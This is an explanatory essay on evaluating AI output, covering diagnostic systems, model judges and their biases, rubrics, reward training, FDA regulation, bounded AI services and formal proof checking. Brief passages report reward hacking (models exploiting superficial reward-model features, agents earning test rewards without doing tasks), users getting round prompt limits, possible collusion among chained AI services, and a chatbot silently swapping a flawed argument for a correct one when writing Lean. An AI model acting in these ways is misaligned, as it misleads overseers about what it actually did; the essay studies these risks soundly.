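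The judges in the newer check had a much simpler task than MYCIN's judges, who had to decide whether a treatment was acceptable before anyone knew the cause of the illness. The language model's answer was easy to judge because the model had to name a disease and the judges had the correct name to compare it with. This did not require turning the model into an expert system. The 66% agreement that worried Reese and colleagues came from hospital cases with long, compound diagnoses, where an answer could be partly right.

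Physicians who use such a system must judge its output without knowing the correct diagnosis. In a randomised trial by Chen and colleagues, 76 physicians each diagnosed five written cases, first alone and then with either internet search or internet search plus RaDaR. Those with RaDaR reached the correct diagnosis in 49.4% of cases, compared with 28.0% for those with search only, and took no longer. But when physicians with RaDaR were wrong, they reported high confidence 65.9% of the time, compared with 27.1% in the other group, so their mistakes were harder for them to notice.

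The trial did not take place in live care, so it could not measure any effect on patients. Chen and colleagues came closer by testing RaDaR on the past records of 113 people who were eventually diagnosed with a rare disease. For 61% of them, RaDaR included the disease in a list of up to ten possible diagnoses at an earlier visit than the one where a doctor first recorded suspecting it. The average lead was just under two months. But everyone in this group had a rare disease, so the study cannot show how many other patients would have had unnecessary tests if doctors had followed the lists.

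### A comparison outside medicine

In automated planning, a program must find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting position to a goal. Specialised planners have done this for decades, and a separate program can check any plan step by step, whatever produced it. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) used 600 puzzles about stacking blocks. Fast Downward, a specialised planner, solved all of them, and o1-preview solved 97.8%. When the researchers replaced the action names with unrelated words, without changing the logic, o1-preview's score fell to 52.8%. The change didn't affect Fast Downward because it doesn't use the meaning of the names.

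A year later, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested newer models on harder problems in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*. GPT-5 solved about as many of the ordinary versions as LAMA, a strong specialised planner, so the specialised system's lead had largely gone. Disguising the names still lowered the language models' scores. The plans were as easy to check as before, because the checker depends on the rules of the puzzle, not on the system that solves it.

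### Language models that read notes for an expert system

DXplain's greatest practical handicap is that somebody has to enter the findings. Feldman and colleagues propose that a language model could extract them from a doctor's notes and translate them into DXplain's vocabulary, and DXplain would then rank the diagnoses. They say preliminary work suggests that a language model can do its part reliably, but they give no figures. Mass General Brigham's *Traditional diagnostic decision support systems outperform generative AI* presents the same idea as a way to improve both technologies.

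The study gives some reason for optimism about using a language model to extract findings for DXplain. In a sample of the cases, all three physicians marked the same 91% of the clinical findings, so a language model's extraction could be checked against a fairly clear standard. The physicians agreed far less about which findings mattered. Of the findings that at least one of them thought relevant, only 20% were chosen by all three, and half were chosen by only one. But DXplain did at least as well with all the findings as with only the relevant ones, so the language model would not have to decide which findings mattered.

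RaDaR's results on coded records show how much detail a translation can lose. A better reader would make fewer mistakes, but it still could not preserve details for which the expert system has no term. DXplain, for example, records a laboratory result only as a relative value such as high or normal, so it may not distinguish a slightly raised result from a dangerously raised one.

Dividing the work this way would make errors easier to locate. A physician could compare the extracted findings with the notes, then use DXplain to see which findings supported a diagnosis. But the physician would still have to read the notes to notice an omission, which would reduce the time saved by using the language model.

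Physicians could also use each kind of system to check the other. In the 36 cases, DXplain missed nine diagnoses in every version, but six of those appeared on the list of at least one of the two language models. Together, the three systems found 33 of the 36 diagnoses, but they gave up to 75 suggestions per case, and a physician would have to decide which ones to pursue.

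## Experiments on judging free-form answers

Evaluators of DXplain and competing systems could check each answer against the name of the correct disease, but essays and research papers have no equivalent answer key. Evaluators instead ask people which answer they prefer, compare the work with an expert's version, have another language model judge it, or write a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a judge marks one at a time. They often combine these methods.

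### Preferences and expert verdicts

To collect preferences, an evaluator shows someone two answers to the same request and asks which is better. A system's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins across many requests. A win rate of 60% can mean that everyone finds one system slightly better, or that 60% of people want something the other 40% dislike. With only one verdict per pair, an evaluator can't tell which. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each pair, so they could see how far opinions split.

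Specialists usually judge longer work by accepting or rejecting it. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, tested its reviewing in 2014 and 2021 by sending the same papers to two committees. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of reviewing.

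The resulting 75% agreement is a raw figure, but the two results together allow a rough correction for chance. Suppose each committee accepts a share r of the papers and the other rejects half of those. They then disagree on r/2 + r/2 = r of all papers, so r is about a quarter. Two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree with probability

0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625

and the corrected agreement is

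(0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.33

This is higher than the 0.18 for MYCIN's judges but still low.

Even judges who agree can be wrong about how well an idea will turn out. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes tests in which reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, but less feasible. When experts carried out the ideas, the model's advantage disappeared, and reviewers rated the projects based on human ideas higher. The models were from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better, but a first impression of an idea could still be a poor guide to its value.

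### Comparison with a reference answer

The simplest way to use a reference answer is to check whether the reply matches it exactly, but this method rejects "The answer to this question is A" when the reference is "A". *A-VERT* (Aguirre, Caso and colleagues, 2025) compares meanings instead. For each question, it uses one group of correct answers, phrased in several ways, and one group of wrong answers. A small language model scores how close the reply is in meaning to each answer, and the reply goes into the group with the closest match.

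They tested the method on 16,380 replies from three language models. People had also marked each reply as right or wrong. The best version accepted 98.7% of the replies that people had marked as right. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on right and wrong replies, was 95.6%, so it must have rejected about 92.5% of the wrong ones. Guessing would score 50% on this measure, so the best version's score was about 91% of the way from guessing to perfect.

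The questions came from exam-style tests and simple reasoning puzzles. The models could phrase their replies freely, but each question had a known answer. The method also needs examples of wrong answers. For some puzzles about who gave what to whom, Aguirre and colleagues found these by listing every name the puzzle generator could use, but nobody could list every possible answer to an essay question.

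Reference answers work less well when a good reply can leave out some of the reference's content or add to it. Researchers at Krakow University of Economics examined whether language models could replace the university's rule-based admissions chatbot, which gave fixed replies. In *Expert Versus Metric-Based Evaluation*, Balsamski, Kanclerz and colleagues (2025) had five models answer 113 admissions questions and compared automatic scores for the replies with the median rating of three experts. One score counted shared word sequences, one compared the meanings of words, and one came from a model judge. The model judge came closest to the experts, but all the scores differed significantly from the experts' ratings.

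That test looked for a systematic difference between two sets of scores, not for agreement. A judge who always gave slightly higher marks than the experts would fail it despite ranking every answer as they did. The scales also differed. The experts' lowest mark was 1 out of 5, so a system that got the lowest mark on every reply would still have scored 0.2. GPT-4o replied "I don't know" to 62 of the 113 questions, and the experts gave it the lowest mark 64 times, yet its overall score was 0.535. On a scale starting at zero, the same marks would have given it about 0.42.

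### Model judges and their biases

A model judge can pick the better of two answers, score a single answer, or compare an answer with a reference. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zheng et al., 2023), the best-known test of the method, found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, which Aguirre and colleagues note is about as often as people agreed with each other. The 80% figure is not corrected for chance. If the two verdicts are equally common, chance alone gives 50% agreement, and the corrected agreement is about 0.6. GPT-4o agreed with clinicians much more closely when it had the name of a disease to compare answers with.

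Zheng and colleagues also tested for three biases. When they swapped the order of two answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict for only 65% of pairs, and GPT-3.5 for 46%. To test for a bias towards length, they took 23 answers that contained a list and padded each one with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-4 preferred the padded version in 2 cases and GPT-3.5 in 21. To test whether models favour their own answers, they compared the models' verdicts with people's. GPT-4's answers won about 10% more often when GPT-4 was the judge, and an early version of Claude favoured its own by about 25%, but they considered their data too limited to establish this bias.

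These judges are now more than three years old, so the effects may differ in size for current ones. Evaluators can reduce the effect of order by asking for each verdict twice, swapping the answers the second time, and counting a win only if the two verdicts match. With a judge as inconsistent as GPT-4 was, this turns about a third of the comparisons into ties. The effect of length is harder to correct for because a longer answer is sometimes better.

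A model judge can also give the same outputs different scores. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) reports that scores on one test of instruction-following varied by up to 2% when the same judge marked the same outputs again with a different random seed, and by 2–4% between the English and Chinese versions of the test. Two models whose scores differ by a point or two on such a test may be equally good.

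### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one broad question, such as whether a report is good, with many smaller ones, such as whether it states a certain fact or supports a certain claim. The judge marks each criterion and adds up the points. A developer can then see which criteria an answer missed, and two very different answers can both score well.

But the score depends on who writes the criteria and who applies them. In *Toward Skill-Native LLMs*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) built tasks that mix mathematics, coding and other checkable steps with open-ended ones such as creative writing. A language model wrote the rubrics for the open-ended steps, and Claude Opus 4.7, one of the 12 models tested, applied them. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 74.8%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 72.7% and Opus with 70.0%. Any bias Opus had towards its own answers wasn't enough to put it first, but it could still have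 affected the gaps between the scores.

Criteria written by experts avoid that problem. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (Jing, 2026) describes DeepResearch Bench II, a test of research reports. Its developers extracted facts and inferences from experts' survey articles, cleaned the list by hand and had specialists revise it. The system under test then has to find this content in other sources. Jing observes that such criteria turn an open research task into "a set of checkable task conditions". The system can choose how to do the research, but the findings it is expected to reach are set in advance.

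This makes reports easier to compare, but a report gets no credit for finding something important that the original article missed. Evaluators of diagnosis programs had the same problem in 1994, when the programs suggested relevant diagnoses that were not on the specialists' lists. A rubric can also fail to detect a lack of original thought. In Jing's example, every citation in a historical report is genuine and supports its sentence, but the main causal argument is another scholar's view, repeated without testing it against the primary sources. The report would pass every check on its facts, sources and structure, but a historian who read the whole report might rightly reject it.

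Two judges may agree closely on each criterion and still disagree about how good the report is. High agreement on a rubric shows that the criteria are clear, but evaluators need separate evidence that the criteria capture what makes a report good.

### Scores that do not show what went wrong

Zhou and Shbita call a task ill-defined if its goals, limits or standards of success are unclear or subjective. They examined two such tasks. In the first, a model has to follow several instructions at once and is scored on existing tests. In the second, it turns a written description into a diagram of the messages passed between parts of a system.

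IFEval, a popular test of instruction-following, avoids subjective judgement by using only instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. Zhou and Shbita tried a hypothetical model that replies "AAA" to everything. It scored 17.55, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, a model from 2019, because "AAA" satisfies some rules about length and letters and the test hardly measures whether a reply makes sense. They also cite a study in which rewording or reordering the instructions lowered IFEval scores by up to 61.8%. The checker is objective and repeatable, but a high score doesn't show that a model can follow the same instructions when they are worded differently.

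Other tests use harder and more natural requests and rely partly or wholly on model judges. They usually combine the results into a single score. When that score is low, a developer can't tell whether the model misunderstood the request, lacked some knowledge, or made a small early error that spoiled the later steps. One test adds instructions one at a time, which shows that models do worse as the list grows but gives little information about which instruction failed or why.

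In the diagram task, a developer who looked only at the combined score would have rejected a prompt change that raised the logic scores of two small models. Two model judges scored each diagram on several criteria, including syntax, logic and completeness. By changing the prompt, Zhou and Shbita raised the logic score of Llama 3.1 8B from 67.7 to 80.6 and that of Granite 3.3 8B from 58.9 to 73.9. The combined score, which gives every criterion equal weight, fell for both models, so Llama's other scores must together have fallen by more than its logic score rose.

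Separate scores are more useful here, but they help locate a fault only if the judges can recognise it. Zhou and Shbita recommend checking syntax with a program that reads the diagram language and gives the same result every time, and using model judges only for narrow questions about meaning.

### Turning an open task into multiple choice

Developers also need scores during training. Reinforcement learning works well in mathematics and programming, where a program can reward a correct answer, but no such program exists for a short story. Developers usually use a reward model instead, which is trained to predict which replies people prefer. The reward model can reward superficial features, and the model in training may learn to produce those features to raise its score.

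Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, changed the question instead:

1. They took about 20,000 requests from existing collections of preferences. Each came with two finished replies, one marked as preferred and one as rejected.
2. They put the two replies in random order, labelled them A and B, and asked the model which was better. The model could reason at length before it answered.
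3. A simple program gave a reward of 1 if the model chose the preferred reply and 0 if it did not.
4. They left out questions that the model already answered correctly more than 85% of the time.

When trained only on these questions, the model began to write very short replies, presumably because it only had to produce a letter. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a small number of ordinary open-ended requests and scored the replies with a reward model, at a tenth of the weight. The final method still depends partly on the kind of score it was meant to replace.

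They compared it with ordinary reward-model training, using the same number of examples and the same computing budget. The table shows average scores on seven tests of open-ended tasks.

| Starting model | Before training | Reward model only | Mostly multiple choice | Difference between methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.66 | 37.47 | 40.76 | +3.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.95 | 28.99 | 31.29 | +2.30 |
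| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.39 | 37.92 | 38.42 | +0.50 |

The first two models already reasoned step by step before answering and the third did not, which Zhang and colleagues think explains the third model's small gain. Almost half of the first model's gain comes from one test, AlpacaEval 2.0, where its score rose from 28.8 to 39.4. Model judges marked most of the seven tests, so some of the improvement may be in qualities that such judges score highly. Length does not seem to be one of them, because the new method's replies were about as long as those from ordinary training.

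Unlike the ordinary training, the new method also used information about which reply people had preferred. To see whether this explained the gain, the researchers trained the first model directly on the same preferences, making the preferred replies more probable and the rejected ones less so. It scored only 33.77. The model therefore seems to have learned something from the multiple-choice format that it did not learn from the preferences alone.

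The multiple-choice question makes answers easy to check, but it leaves out much of the original task. It tests whether a model can recognise the better of two finished replies, and a good critic may still write badly. It can't reward a third reply that is better than both. The "correct" answer is just the reply that the data marks as preferred, so the program marks the other reply wrong even if half of all readers would have chosen it. The program adds no errors of its own, but it reproduces every mistake and matter of taste in the original preferences, so it doesn't resolve disagreements over what makes a reply good.

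### Short answers and fast progress

Progress is easiest to see on tests with short, checkable answers. One such test, Humanity's Last Exam, has more than 2,000 difficult questions from many disciplines, all with known answers. The paper that introduced it, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025), reported a best score of 8% on the full set. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The newer model could use tools, which may account for some of the rise. Chance would typically move a score on a test this large by less than two points, far too little to explain the improvement.

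The AI Now Institute (2025) objected that the test measures "only a very narrow ability to answer clear, closed-ended questions". The test covers a very broad range of subjects, so it is narrow in the form of its answers. That form also lets anyone compare two scores from almost two years apart. The scores show that models became much better at answering hard questions, but they don't measure whether models became better at deciding which questions to ask.

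### Is the gap between checkable and open-ended work growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They cite a study by Kirgis and colleagues that all three co-authored. In the study, AI agents received the central questions of two unpublished research papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results as they would conference submissions, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejecting both.

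Such a gap could arise because developers can reward a model automatically for correct code or mathematics, and so can train it much more on those tasks. But poor measurement could also make a gap appear to grow when none exists. If a model improved from 8% to 74% on an open-ended task and the judges were wrong 30% of the time, then by the formula for unreliable judges they would report an improvement from 33% to 60%. The same improvement on a task that was scored accurately would look much larger.

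Unreliable judges can't easily explain the two rejections, however. Such judges would accept some bad papers and reject some good ones, but in this study all the verdicts were against acceptance. The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision. The AI reviews also raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and both had abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The human graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question, but this would not have affected the AI reviews.

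The length of the task might also explain the failures. He and colleagues found that leading models scored 4 to 10 percentage points lower when a question with a checkable answer became one step in a longer task that called for different skills. Open-ended projects tend to be long and varied, so part of their difficulty may be unrelated to how hard they are to check. But the agents completed all the engineering in the same six days without human help, so length alone does not explain why the research was poor. Some of the failures, however, were on checkable matters, since both papers broke the conference's technical requirements and the agents ignored strict limits on length.

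The study is therefore evidence of a real gap in performance, at least for AI research. Repeating the experiment on one of the papers with a different model and software gave similar results. But two papers from a single period can't show that the gap is growing.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is a November 2026 update from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR's researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations, an open-ended task. They considered none of the designs useful, but rated some newer models "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises *MIT Technology Review*'s account of the update.

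It is hard to say whether that improvement was slower than the progress on checkable tasks. METR's earlier results showed that the length of task a model could complete doubled every four months, or eightfold in a year. But nobody knows how many doublings separate "clearly below the bar" from "borderline above" it. Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify.

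Measurement is probably not the only thing diverging, because the agents' research was much worse than their engineering. The gap in performance may be growing, but the evidence is thin. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly with newer models, but each round will need new unpublished papers and therefore new graders, who may be stricter or more lenient than the last. Blind grading like that used by Yu and colleagues for MYCIN would help. If other specialists in the field graded the agents' papers alongside human ones without knowing which were which, the human papers' scores would show how strict each group was.

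## Limiting a general model: task, answer format and automatic check

Developers can make a general model's output easier to judge without replacing the model with an expert system. They can restrict its task, restrict the form of its answers, or let it work freely and accept only output that passes an automatic check. These options roughly limit the inputs, the answers and the criterion of correctness, respectively, and some of the limits can be enforced much more reliably than others.

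### Approval for a stated use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical software only for an intended use, meaning the purpose the maker offers it for, such as flagging possible bleeding on brain scans. A tester can work out from this use which patients to sample and what counts as a correct output. The maker doesn't have to show that the program can find fractures, but may not market it for finding them.

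According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, most AI devices have reached the market after their makers showed that they were "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale in intended use, technology and test performance. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, mostly for radiology, cardiology and neurology, but apparently no generative ones. In March 2026 it gave a "breakthrough designation" to RecovryAI's generative application for patients. The designation speeds up review but does not allow the company to sell the device.

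In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance and proposes no change of policy, so it is better evidence of the agency's concerns than of its future rules. One concern is that the intended use of a generative device is harder to limit. *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists the reasons: users can type anything, the device may perform several subtasks, its output varies, and its behaviour can change if someone changes the model, the prompt or the way it retrieves documents.

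Device makers also often build on another company's general model and can see little of how it works. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* includes this risk in its account of the paper. An expert system's rules change only when its owner edits them, but a supplier may update a model that a device maker rents over the internet, and the old test results then describe a different system. The FDA asked whether model developers should be able to give it confidential information about their models for use in reviews. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that this would not authorise a model for any use, and that each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

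The FDA (2026) describes benchmark tests and clinical confirmation before release, followed by monitoring in proportion to the risk. Monitoring is more important for a chatbot than for a program that reads scans, because the chatbot's future inputs are much harder to sample. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the risk would depend partly on how independently the software acts, from giving information to acting entirely on its own. Giving the software a less independent role makes its mistakes less dangerous without making them easier to recognise.

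Regulating by intended use leaves a large gap, because intended use depends on what the maker claims. A company that sells a general chatbot without medical claims usually needs no authorisation, even if many people ask the chatbot about their symptoms. When the trade publication MedTech Dive reported on the discussion paper, the number of such consumer tools was growing quickly, but no regulated generative device was on the market.

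### An instruction to stay on one task

The easiest way to limit a general model to one task is to write the restriction into its prompt. For example, a clinic might tell a model to discuss only exercises after knee surgery. The instruction makes other replies less likely, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can still produce a poem or a drug dose. MYCIN could not write a poem in response to any request, because its program contained nothing that could produce one.

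A tester therefore has to estimate both how well the model performs its task and how often it strays from it. If the clinic's model receives a million messages a year, 3% of them are about something else, and the model answers 1% of those when it shouldn't, it gives 300 replies a year that nobody has approved it to give. If it answered none of 3,000 such messages in a test, the likely maximum would be about 30 a year, by the 3/n rule. But a user who wants to get round the instruction will look for wording that the tester did not try.

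Limits outside the model are harder to get around. If the clinic's software has no connection to the pharmacy, the model cannot order a drug, however a request is worded. A second program can also block messages on other subjects, although it will make mistakes too.

A strict limit on the task can also do harm because it can leave out what matters most, as with MYCIN and the cholera patient. A patient recovering from knee surgery may mention a swollen, painful calf, which can be a sign of a blood clot. This is not a question about exercises, but it may be the most important message the patient sends. The clinic has to decide beforehand whether the model should decline, answer, or tell the patient to call a doctor.

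### Drexler's bounded services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a much larger use of bounded tasks in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that a growing collection of AI services could provide the same range of abilities as a single general agent pursuing long-term goals, the form many researchers expected advanced AI to take. Each service would perform a bounded task with limited time and resources. Some would design and test new services, so the collection could eventually cover any task that people wanted done.

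Translation was one of Drexler's examples. A good translation system needs broad knowledge of the world, but its task ends when it has produced the translation, and it needs no further goals. He also argued that developers who optimise a system strongly for one task will tend to remove abilities the task doesn't need. Such a service would be easier to test than a general agent, because its developers would know what it was for.

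One objection is that agents will win in competition. Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that a system that can act for itself, and choose what to learn from and what to compute, will outperform one that only gives advice. In Drexler's view, people can still give an agent a bounded job and use separate services to propose plans, criticise them and carry them out. This reply is convincing for work that divides into stages, but weaker for work such as running a company in a fast-moving market, where stopping for approval can put the company at a disadvantage.

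Another objection is that testing each service separately does not test the combination, and a chain of bounded services might behave like the agent that Drexler wanted to avoid. He thought developers could reduce this risk by having systems with different training and information check one another, since these differences would make collusion harder. Such checks may help against collusion, but they might not reveal an ordinary fault that appears only when services work together.

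Another objection is that training one general model may be cheaper than training thousands of narrow ones. Events have largely supported this, as companies built general models first and then narrowed them by prompting or further training. Drexler's distinction between broad knowledge and broad goals still applies to those models, because a company can use one for translation without giving it any other task. But his idea that strong optimisation would remove unneeded abilities does not apply to a general model that has only been given an instruction in its prompt.

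Nor do firm limits on time and resources make a service easy to judge, as the specialists' disagreement over MYCIN's prescriptions suggests.

### Restricting the form of an answer

Developers can fully enforce a limit on the form of an answer, at least when they run the model themselves. A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. In restricted decoding, the software assigns zero probability to any token that cannot lead to a permitted answer, rescales the other probabilities and selects the next token from those that remain. The permitted answers may be a list of labels or any text that fits a grammar, such as the rules for a computer-readable format.

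Suppose a model has to name one of three bacteria: *Neisseria meningitidis*, *Streptococcus pneumoniae* or *Streptococcus agalactiae*. For simplicity, each word is one token. Without restrictions, the model starts with "The" 70% of the time, "Streptococcus" 18% and "Neisseria" 12%. The software blocks "The", so the other two rise to 60% and 40%. After "Neisseria", the only allowed word is "meningitidis". After "Streptococcus", the unrestricted model would write "mitis" 80% of the time, "pneumoniae" 15% and "agalactiae" 5%. The software blocks "mitis" because that species is not on the list, so the other two rise to 75% and 25%.

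| Answer | Probability without restrictions | Share among the three permitted answers | Probability with restricted decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Neisseria meningitidis* | 12% | 77% | 40% |
| *Streptococcus pneumoniae* | 2.7% | 17% | 45% |
| *Streptococcus agalactiae* | 0.9% | 6% | 15% |

Of the permitted answers, the model assigns *Neisseria* by far the highest probability, but with restricted decoding it most often names *S. pneumoniae*. This happens because the software lets the model begin an answer that isn't permitted, which it then has to complete as *S. pneumoniae*. Developers can avoid this when the list is short by having the model score each complete answer, but they can only approximate that comparison when a grammar permits millions of answers.

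Experiments have given conflicting results on whether restricted formats make models less accurate. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) found that strict formats lowered scores on reasoning tasks but sometimes raised them on classification. Critics objected that the prompts for the restricted and free answers were not equally good. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng et al., 2025) found that restricted decoding improved accuracy by up to 4%, even on school mathematics problems whose answers need little structure.

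The results may differ because some formats let the model reason before it answers and others don't. In *CRANE*, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) showed that a grammar which permits only the final answer can prevent a model from working through intermediate steps. Their method let the model reason freely and applied the grammar only to the parts that had to be in a formal notation. On two tests of symbolic reasoning, it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than the alternatives, including fully restricted and unrestricted decoding. A developer who wants a label can therefore probably avoid most of the loss in accuracy by asking for the reasoning first.

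A fixed answer format makes scoring much simpler. In the comparison of Exomiser with language models, restricting the models to valid disease codes would have eliminated unmatched answers. But the restriction also hides useful information, because a model that would have answered "none of these" has to choose something from the list unless the developer includes that option. An answer in the correct format can also still be wrong. A dose field that accepts only numbers excludes "two spoonfuls" but accepts 500 milligrams when the patient needs 50.

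### Free search with a checked result

In the third approach, the developer doesn't limit how the model searches for an answer, but counts only results that pass an automatic check. This suits problems whose answers are easier to check than to find, and its most striking successes are in mathematics.

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with AI. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with *n* yes/no variables and a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". The question is whether some set of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the possibilities takes about 2ⁿ steps. Better methods existed, but the hypothesis said that every method must take at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed number c above zero. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm multiplies a modest factor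 by

2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n)))

where O(...) means "at most a constant times". As n grows, the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n, so it eventually falls below cn for every c. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a proof that an internal Claude model discovered.

Both companies also wrote their results in Lean, a language for definitions, theorems and proofs. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. The result of the check doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the proof, how many attempts failed, or how persuasive the explanation sounds. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote on the *Computational Complexity* blog that he had not verified the proof but it was safe to treat the hypothesis as disproved. By then two other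 researchers had posted simpler versions of the proof, and three leading specialists had agreed to study it with OpenAI.

Most automatic checks are much weaker. A program that tests an agent's code usually runs it on some examples, and code can pass those and fail on others. Bercovich advises people who write such tests to ask whether an agent could get the reward without doing the task. After he closes off a way to cheat, he runs the normal solution again, because the fix may have made the task impossible.

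A valid proof can still be useless in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated how large a problem must be before the new algorithm does anything other than try every possibility. For the version with the best bound, the number of variables and clauses must reach about 2^131,071, far more than any computer could store. The result matters for theory because many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). But it would not help someone who needed a faster program for real puzzles, and the checker tested only whether the proof was valid.

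### What a proof checker leaves to people

A checker shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but somebody still has to decide whether the statement matches what the mathematicians meant. For example, the claim that a single fast algorithm solves 3-SAT for every n would be a major theorem, while the claim that for every n there is a fast algorithm is trivial, because a program for one value of n could store all the answers. The two statements use almost the same words, and a checker would accept a valid proof of either.

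Szeider therefore read OpenAI's formal statement and found that it correctly expressed the intended result, though with a slightly weaker bound than the one in the written paper. Checking a statement is usually far less work than checking the proof. One release of AI-written mathematics listed its main results with the axioms each one used, so a reader had twelve statements to examine instead of 249 pages, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out. But the statements may depend on many definitions, and a mistake in a definition would be just as serious.

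Lean may also check a different proof from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a deliberately wrong argument for a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 when x is 0, instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to translate the argument into Lean, the chatbot used the correct form without saying so. Lean accepted the resulting proof, which was valid, but the original argument was still wrong.

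Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper controls the size of a function using four extra derivatives of another function. The corresponding estimate in Lean needs five, so it is weaker. Another step uses a different bound and argument in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code does not establish every step of the written proof, but they do not say that the written proof is wrong.

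They also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in ordinary mathematical writing, and that the problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This is a worst-case result, and mathematicians resolve most such ambiguities easily. The differences hardly matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but they matter a lot to someone who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse one of its steps. According to Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), even experts found most of OpenAI's October papers hard to read, and the checker does not cover the explanation.

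Translation into Lean can also cause correct proofs to be rejected. *LeanSide* (2026) tested a system that converts students' proofs into Lean to look for errors. Experts considered 56 of the 137 proofs fully correct, but the system marked 11 of these as containing an error and four as incomplete. A system can therefore often reject valid informal proofs even if its checker never accepts an invalid formal proof.

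Formal proofs also need details that mathematicians leave out. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) discusses a short proof about randomised algorithms that requires n^k × 2^(−n) to be less than 1. If k is 2, this is false for n = 2, 3 and 4, so Lean requires a separate argument for short inputs. It also requires a proof that a computer can combine a few simple logical operations quickly, which is obvious to any specialist but laborious to formalise. Language models now do much of this work, which makes the method practical for more problems, but not for questions that have no formal criterion.

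Models can also write the formal statements. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in the CLEVER benchmark. The benchmark's check, which compares each specification with a reference version, accepted 81.3%. Such a check is possible only if someone has already written a correct specification, in which case the user has little need for the model to write another.

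### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Proof checkers can also show that software has certain properties. This used to take so much work that few projects attempted it. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic and its partner Theorem report in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

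The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any cause a crash. Each library already had small test programs for this. The researchers turned those tests into formal statements, and Claude then tried to prove that no permitted input could cause a crash. If a bug made a statement false, it had to be fixed before the proof could succeed. Some of the bugs Claude found had gone undetected for years.

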